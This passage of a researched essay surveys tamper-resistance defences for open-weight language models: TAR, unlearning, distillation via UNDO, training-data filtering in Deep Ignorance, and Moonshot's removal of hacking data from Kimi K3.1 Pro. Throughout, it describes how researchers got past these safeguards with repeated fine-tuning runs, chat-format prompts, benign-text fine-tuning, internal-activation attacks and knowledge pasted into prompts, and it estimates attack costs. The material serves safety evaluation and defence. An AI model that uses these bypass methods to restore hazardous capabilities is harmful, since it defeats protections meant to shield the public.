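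The results also depended on which attacks the researchers had simulated. One type of attack raised an early version's accuracy on hazardous biology to 58.7%. After they added a short version of that attack to the training, accuracy under the attack was 29.7%. They took this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. That is true before a release, but afterwards an attacker can study the finished model and look for an attack the developer did not simulate.

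### Repeating the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried this on TAR and RepNoise, a defence that also scrambles a model's representations of harmful text. The first version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

They first repeated three of the TAR team's own attacks five times each, using the same code and changing only the random order of the training examples. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack got above 60%, not far below the undefended model. The original figures were within the range of the repeats, so the TAR team had not misreported them. But an attacker can run an attack several times and keep the best result. If each run had a hypothetical 30%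 chance of working, at least one of five would work 83% of the time.

Attacks also became more reliable when the team used a standard software library for the fine-tuning or made small changes to the settings. Averaging the results of all the attacks hid some of the weakness, because a real attacker would look for the method that works best rather than pick one at random. In biology, 20 of the 28 attacks in the original tests were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used a common, cheap form of fine-tuning that largely broke the defence, as the TAR team had itself reported.

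In one case, the hazardous knowledge was available without any tampering. The original test gave the model bare multiple-choice questions and checked which answer letter had the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the full answers, the first released TAR model scored above 45% instead of about 25%.

A second release fixed this but was worse at harmless biology, often answering questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. The general-knowledge test in the TAR paper had missed most of this damage, probably because picking one of four letters takes much less fluency than writing out a solution. Protecting one safeguard had also weakened another, as the model gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the requests in one safety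 test, up from 4.3%.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone and that should not have contained the blocked knowledge. The model recovered most of its accuracy on hazardous biology. It could not have learned the answers from this text, so it must still have had most of the knowledge. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, which makes the knowledge harder to retrieve but does not remove it.

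Tamirisa and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They traced the problem with the chat format to hazardous material in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities, so they cleaned the data and retrained the model. They also found that a software library had been overriding their random settings, so the test attacks had presented examples in orders the model had already seen in training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results varied after 1,000 steps, but found that the model still consistently resisted nearly all of their attacks at 500 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds" of steps.

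The two teams' results are compatible if TAR delays most attacks by a few hundred fine-tuning steps and then becomes unreliable. That would be an improvement on refusals that disappear after six steps, but a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model, because an attacker can keep fine-tuning past 500 steps.

### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Other unlearning methods also leave knowledge in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from a Llama 3 model, then tried five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows four of the models. The conversation score measures how well a model answers open-ended questions.

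| Model | Hazardous biology, before attacks | After the most effective tampering | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Before the attacks, representation rerouting looked almost perfect because it had removed the biology knowledge and the model could still hold a conversation. TAR was by far the hardest to reverse, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent. Che and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could easily undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps.

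They also proposed tampering as a test for closed models, whose weights outsiders can't change. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load, and developers could similarly test a model with stronger attacks than its users can carry out. In the experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more hazardous knowledge than the best prompt attacks did, and the two tended to succeed on the same models. A developer that fine-tunes its own model before launch may therefore get an estimate of what future jailbreaks could extract that errs on the high side. Testing with known jailbreaks shows only the minimum that an attacker could extract.

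In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why a model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has lost an ability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. The second model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean, since it had never learned the language. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model on both Korean and English text.

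The two models now behaved alike but had very different weights. When the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last. A developer can suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the model into a new one with random starting weights. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it does not acquire most of the suppressed ability. DeepSeek's distilled models similarly lost R1's political censorship because the training examples contained so little of it. Developers who already distil their models could add an unlearning step beforehand.

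Distilling into a model of the same size costs nearly as much as training it again. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the existing model instead of replacing it completely:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the weights after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the suppressed model to destroy. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ only noise is left. The developer then repairs the damaged model by training it to copy the suppressed model's outputs. A larger $\alpha$ removes more of the hidden ability, but the repair requires more training.

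At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining requires labels for all of it. These results come from tests on languages and arithmetic with models of around 100 million weights, less than a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b. The method also made unlearning more robust on the weapons questions. The cost would be a much bigger obstacle for a frontier developer, which would have to spend more than half its original training budget again.

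Tse and colleagues point out that even after knowledge of a subject has been completely removed from a capable model, the model can still use information in its prompt. Someone with a textbook on that subject can paste in the relevant pages.

### Newer defences and better tests

Later defences have not done much better than TAR. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including their own version of TAR, to three models with about 8 billion weights and ran the full set of attacks. None reliably resisted the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two newer methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, seriously damaged the Llama models' general abilities and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

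They also tested a refusal model that the TAR team had released. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its general-knowledge score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with harmful examples as 2% of the data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B was 0.07 instead of 0.56. On a Llama model, though, it fell only to 0.41. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer conversations could easily have a few bad examples in its data, so a defence like this may prevent accidents. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences the researchers tuned kept harmfulness below 0.82.

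*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Some attacks do not involve fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two methods needing very little computation raised the success rate of attacks on recent defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and the test. It concludes that these defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance, because someone who runs the model can interfere with its prompts or internal computations with far fewer resources.

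Given these results, defences need wider testing than most have had. Qi and colleagues recommended that developers of a defence state exactly which attacks it should withstand, design attacks to break it, repeat them with different random settings, and measure the damage to other abilities. *TamperTest* adds measurements throughout the fine-tuning run, because a test only at the end can miss the point where an attacker would want to stop. It combines these measurements into a single figure, the tamper resistance integral.

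Papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Casper and colleagues also found that most developers of frontier open models report no tampering tests. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

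### Resistance as a price

Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance and that its value is in raising their initial costs. There is a ceiling on how much it can raise them. If $C_{\text{undo}}$ is the cost of reversing the safeguard, an attacker who wants a model with a given dangerous ability has to pay no more than

$$C = \min(C_{\text{undo}},\; C_{\text{retrain}},\; C_{\text{other}})$$

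$C_{\text{retrain}}$ is the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, and $C_{\text{other}}$ is the cost of getting the same ability from a different model. $C_{\text{other}}$ falls to almost nothing once people can download an equally capable model without the safeguard, or a copy of the protected model with the safeguard removed.

The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor measure of $C_{\text{undo}}$, because a step can process any number of examples and takes more computation on a larger model. The cost in dollars is easier to interpret. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that it cost about $200 to test a model of about 7 billion weights, trained without dangerous biology data, by fine-tuning it for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. At the same price per token, one of TAR's 500-step attacks would cost about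 $5.50, assuming 64 passages per step and 256 tokens per passage. This covers only the computing. Finding suitable data and someone who knows how to use it could easily cost more, though AI agents that can do machine-learning work are making the expertise cheaper.

The cost of an attack also falls over time. The essay uses Epoch AI's estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these reduce the cost of that result by a factor of about 4.2 each year. For an attack to still cost $10,000 after three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 at release if only hardware improves, or about $740,000 if algorithms also improve at this rate. The second figure may be too high, because algorithmic progress is uneven and may lower the cost of fine-tuning less than the cost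 of training from scratch.

Larger models might be more expensive to attack, but the author of the essay knew of no published measurements. The essay models the cost as

$$C_{\text{undo}} = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^k$$

where $C_0$ is the known cost for a model with $N_0$ weights, $N$ is the size of the new model, and $k$ describes how quickly the cost grows. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, a model with 700 billion weights would cost $20,000 to attack if $k$ is 1. To reach the $27,000 and $740,000 targets, $k$ would have to be about 1.07 and 1.78. For a 70-billion-weight model, it would have to be about 2.1 and 3.6. Costs may well grow more slowly than this, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples.

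A useful claim about a safeguard would resemble the rating of a physical safe. As Qi and colleagues explain, a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can never be opened. A developer could similarly report the cheapest successful attack that independent testers found, how much money and working time it took, what data the testers needed, and how capable the model was afterwards. The claim would need a date because attacks will get cheaper.

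The value of making fine-tuning more expensive depends on the attacker. According to the essay, people who can afford to make and weaponise a pathogen in a laboratory may not be deterred by another $10,000. A teenager with a gaming computer might be deterred, unless someone else has already paid for the fine-tuning and uploaded the resulting model.

Attackers may find training data harder to get than computing power. If a model merely hides its knowledge, they can recover it with a few examples or even unrelated text. To teach a model something it never learned, however, they need good material on the subject, and cheaper chips do not make restricted or unpublished material easier to find.

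## Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

TAR and other unlearning methods try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. Developers who filter training data instead delete documents on a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns from them. Every downloaded copy then lacks that knowledge, whoever runs it and whatever software they use.

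Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training has worked much better for biology than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small models from scratch without documents on sensitive biology. In 2026, Moonshot removed hacking material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models, but the model remained strong at hacking.

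### Sorting half a billion documents

O'Brien and Casper's team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Like the TAR researchers, they tested their models on the WMDP biology questions. Their training data contained about 499 million documents, mostly English web pages.

The first stage of the researchers' filter was a keyword list. A Llama model picked out specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive biology, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the collection without further checks. This kind of text search takes very little computation and can run on ordinary processors.

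The keyword list caught 98% of the sensitive documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. On the web, where such documents are rarer, that share would be lower. The list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so it would flag a lot of ordinary medical writing.

The second stage was a classifier that read the flagged documents and cleared some of them. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents for this task. Most of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a Llama model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same facts in other kinds of text. They set the threshold low, removing a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1.

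The strictest version of the filter deleted every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage that used more scientific text, about 43 million documents in total. Another version added the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. The researchers replaced the deleted text by repeating some of the remaining text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

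Using both stages throughout took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. About half of these operations went to generating examples for the classifier. Filtering probably cost more than 0.83% as much as training in chip time, because it occupied 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, while training a model took about 15,600. The operation count leaves out work done on ordinary processors, and the filter may not have used the chips' full capacity. A developer can spread the cost by training several models on the same filtered collection, as this team did.

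### What the filtered models knew

The models had 6.9 billion weights each. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so before testing the models, the researchers removed 405 questions that three other language models could each answer from the four choices alone, which left 868.

They also ran a version that didn't show the model the answer choices. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

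| Filter | Sensitive biology, choices shown | Sensitive biology, choices hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

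The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't see the answer choices. When they could, they scored roughly half as far above guessing as the unfiltered model did, perhaps because a model can sometimes rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one.

Filtering changed general ability little, despite the higher averages in the last two rows. In the third row, nearly all of the gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage. None of the general tests focuses on medicine or virology, where the deleted documents would matter most, so a hospital that wanted a model for vaccine research might notice a loss that does not appear in these averages.

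The unfiltered model was also a weak baseline. The researchers stopped training once it reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test, to save their budget for comparing filters. It scored 43.0% on the 868 harder questions, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scored 64.6%. A stronger model trained on filtered data might infer more of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

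### Resistance to further training

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 sensitive biology papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They found that the filtered models resisted this far better than unfiltered models with safeguards added after training, and reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods.

The papers used in the attack included those from which experts had written the test questions, which helped the attacker. But the researchers had also drawn the filter's keyword list from papers in the same collection, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer protecting a real release would have to guess which facts an attacker might want.

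Fine-tuning on harmless text showed the difference between missing and hidden knowledge more clearly. Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. The filtered models' scores on sensitive biology stayed the same, as one would expect if they had little hidden knowledge to recover.

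Filtering did poorly against one attack, in which the researchers altered the models' internal computations as the models answered, without changing the weights. Scores on the multiple-choice questions rose surprisingly far. The attack failed when the researchers hid the answer choices, so it may have made the models better at guessing from the choices rather than revealing knowledge of biology. Filtering combined with circuit breaking resisted the attack better.

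Besides filtering, the team tried teaching the model false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the sensitive papers with wrong facts, and the team added the altered papers to the final stage of training. This did not improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the model's score on sensitive biology. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the model more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped it guess.

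### The price of putting the knowledge back

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Two are for processing the token, and four are for working out how to adjust the weights. For 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens, the attack therefore needs about

$$6 \times (6.9\times10^{9}) \times (3\times10^{8}) \approx 1.2\times10^{19}$$

operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine hours, for roughly $17 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

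In practice, O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $68 at the same price. The estimate in the Effective Altruism Forum essay on tamper resistance is higher, at about $200, but all three figures are less than the price of a good phone.

Training the model used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack and about 460 times as many chip-hours, which would cost $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A developer can therefore spend tens of thousands of dollars training a model and have evidence of resistance only to an attack costing less than $100. Undoing the filter may cost much more, because the experiment tested a fixed amount of fine-tuning and did not measure how much would fully restore the missing knowledge.

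The researchers made a similar point about their own result. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the chips, code and skill to run thousands more, so the extra steps cost very little.

Computing is also the easiest part of the attack to buy. The computing cost leaves out failed runs, the wages of someone who can set up the fine-tuning, and above all the training data. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, but that covered several subjects and included the test questions as well as the papers, so it is too high an estimate for one attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good collection of training data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

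Even that figure is uncertain. The WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public database, so the main work was selecting them. Someone who wanted a model to help make a weapon would need more specific material and would have to recognise which parts were correct. But nobody has established how much material is enough, and a small, well-chosen set might teach a model more than the 24,453 papers would.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

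Tse and colleagues warned that a user can paste missing facts into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of sensitive biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's use of sensitive text in the prompt as well as its recall of training data. Models with both data filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract, which anyone with the weights can do.

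Filtering is likely to protect less as models get better at working from long documents. Kimi K3.1 Pro can already take in a million tokens at once, enough for several textbooks. Deep Ignorance argues that a model adds little if it merely repeats a paper that a person could find with a search engine. This is convincing for single facts, but less convincing for a model that can compare dozens of papers, find where two of them disagree and diagnose a failed experiment. A novice may find the papers easily and still need that kind of help to use them.

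O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate database, which the model could search only when working for trusted users. The access rules would be a runtime control, but a thief who copied only the weights would not get the database.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking data

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and made it available through its apps and API. The weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with much more post-training (the training that follows initial training on large amounts of text). Much of the post-training was reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

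As Moonshot increased this training, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for a middle stage of training and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

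It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each task, the model received the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choosing despite the usual defences.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores on the company's test:

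| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

With no data removed, the new training raised the score by 57.2 points. Removing the hacking data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

Three attempts per task make the effect look somewhat smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance $p$ of solving a task in one attempt would follow from the reported score $P$:

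$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/3}$$

This gives 13% for K3, 54% for K3.1 Pro without the cuts and 43% for the released model. By this measure, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the improvement. These figures are a rough guide because real tasks differ in difficulty, but the released model is clearly far better at hacking than K3.

### Why most of the hacking ability remained

One likely reason is that Moonshot started filtering late. K3.1 Pro began with the weights of K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Filtering security material out of later training could not erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered all their training data from the start.

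Starting earlier might not have been enough, because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, follow data through a large program, test an idea and try something else when it fails. Developers want programming assistants to do the same when they fix bugs. On a general test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 66.4%. Removing enough training to make K3.1 Pro bad at hacking might well have ruined its ordinary programming too.

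The test also gave K3.1 Pro much of the information it needed, including the source code and a hint, so the model relied less on remembering facts about particular flaws. The biology models similarly did well when they had the right abstract to read. A test that asked K3.1 Pro to recall known attacks without any source code might have shown a larger effect from the cuts, but it would have been a worse measure of what a real attacker could do with the model.

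Sensitive biology is easier to filter out of training data than security knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as the properties of a particular virus. Security knowledge appears throughout ordinary writing about software, and a model can also discover much of it by experimenting with programs during reinforcement learning.

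Hacking ability may be easier to restore than knowledge of biology, because an attacker who continued training the model would have plenty of published software flaws to train it on, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack on a test program worked. Biology has no equally easy check, because someone has to do the experiment.

The size of K3.1 Pro is a more practical obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. Just holding a model that large in memory takes eighteen 80 GB chips, and fine-tuning takes more. The hardware needed would stop most individuals, but not a criminal group that can rent a cluster, and size does not protect smaller models.

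*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would push the most advanced hacking ability any further. Maier also reports the company's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot's defence of the release therefore does not depend on K3.1 Pro being weak at hacking.

This is also marginal-risk reasoning, but a comparison with closed models is weaker than one with open models, because developers can still filter and monitor the closed ones. On Moonshot's test, the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash to below it, so they may have kept the release from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone could download.

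K3 also gives some reason to think that refusals would not compensate. The joint UK–US study of K3 used a test that, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete attack. TechInformed reports that K3 did not manage to run code of its choosing in any of the 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser. The strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, so its limited skill did more to prevent harm than its training to refuse, and K3.1 Pro is much more skilled.

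Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, particularly organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years. The cuts may have reduced this benefit, because a defender often needs to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. Moonshot's test measured attacks, so it cannot show how much the cuts affected defenders.

It was still useful for Moonshot to publish scores with and without the cuts. Other developers say they filter their training data, but when O'Brien and colleagues did their study, they knew of no frontier developer that had given precise details of what it removed and how well this worked. Without Moonshot's comparison, outsiders would have known only that the company had removed hacking data, and might reasonably have expected a much larger effect.

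### Harms that need no special knowledge

Filtering training data does less to prevent harms that require only a model's willingness to comply. A model needs no rare facts to write a threatening letter or pretend to be someone's grandson who needs money. It can do both with the user's request and ordinary knowledge of how people write.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with two models of 1.7 billion weights. Another research team had trained one on ordinary data and the other on data it had filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average. It was substantially more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of a model complying.

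These models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Models may learn to recognise and reject abuse partly by reading it, which could explain the result. A model that has never seen a racist insult may be worse at recognising a request for one. Leaving dangerous biology out of training is useful because the model cannot supply a fact it does not have, but almost any fluent model can produce an insult if it does not refuse.

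A developer could therefore filter a small body of specialised knowledge out of the training data and use refusal training for everything else. An attacker could still remove the refusals just as easily, so the filter would reduce only the harms that depend on the missing knowledge.

### Token-level filtering and removable weights

Deleting whole documents wastes harmless text. If a 10,000-token chapter on the history of vaccines has one sensitive passage of 200 tokens, a document filter either keeps the passage or loses the other 9,800 tokens. A token-level filter removes only the passage from what the model learns to predict. The developer gives each token $x_t$ a marker $m_t$, which is 0 for sensitive tokens and 1 for the rest, and minimises

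$$-\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The sensitive tokens then add nothing to the sum, so the model gets no reward for predicting them. But it still takes them as input, and may learn something from them if they help it predict the harmless text that follows. The developer can prevent this by replacing the sensitive tokens with a blank, but this leaves gaps in the text.

Token-level filtering needs a classifier that can judge individual words in context, which is harder than judging a document. For example, "incubate for two days" is harmless in a yoghurt recipe but may be an important detail in a paper on growing viruses. Token-level filtering would also do little to limit a model's hacking ability if that ability comes mostly from learning ordinary programming.

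Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material but confine it to weights that the developer can remove. The developer divides the weights into a general part $\theta_g$ and a removable part $\theta_r$, and labels each training text $x$ with $d(x) = 1$ if it is dangerous and 0 otherwise. In a simple version, each training step is

$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \eta\,(1-d(x))\,\nabla_{\theta_g}\mathcal{L}(x), \qquad \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r}\mathcal{L}(x)$$

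Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for predicting the text badly, $\nabla$ is the direction of weight change that increases this penalty fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Dangerous text changes only the removable weights, while other text changes both parts. Before release, the developer deletes $\theta_r$. The general part must then work alone, so the developer must also switch off the removable part during some of the training.

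Removable weights could work better than filtering when the classifier misses a dangerous document. If a filter overlooks a paper on a dangerous virus, the whole model learns from it. With removable weights, $\theta_r$ may already predict much of that paper correctly because it has learned from similar ones, which leaves less for the general weights to learn. Whether this happens depends on how cleanly the training separates the two parts. A developer could check by deleting $\theta_r$, fine-tuning the remaining weights on dangerous text, and comparing their learning speed with that of a model never trained on such text. Lee and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to expose hidden knowledge of Korean.

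One training run could then produce two models, a complete one for vetted laboratories and a reduced one for public download. The two would differ in the model file, whereas Fable and Mythos differ in Anthropic's software, so people who downloaded the reduced model could not get the complete one by changing settings. They could still paste in a paper or train the model further to supply missing knowledge.

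The developer would also have to guard the removed weights, which might be much easier to steal than a whole model. If they made up 1% of a file the size of gpt-oss-120b, a thief would need to copy only that 1%, because the rest would already be public. At one megabyte a second, that would take about 11 minutes, compared with 18 hours for the full file.
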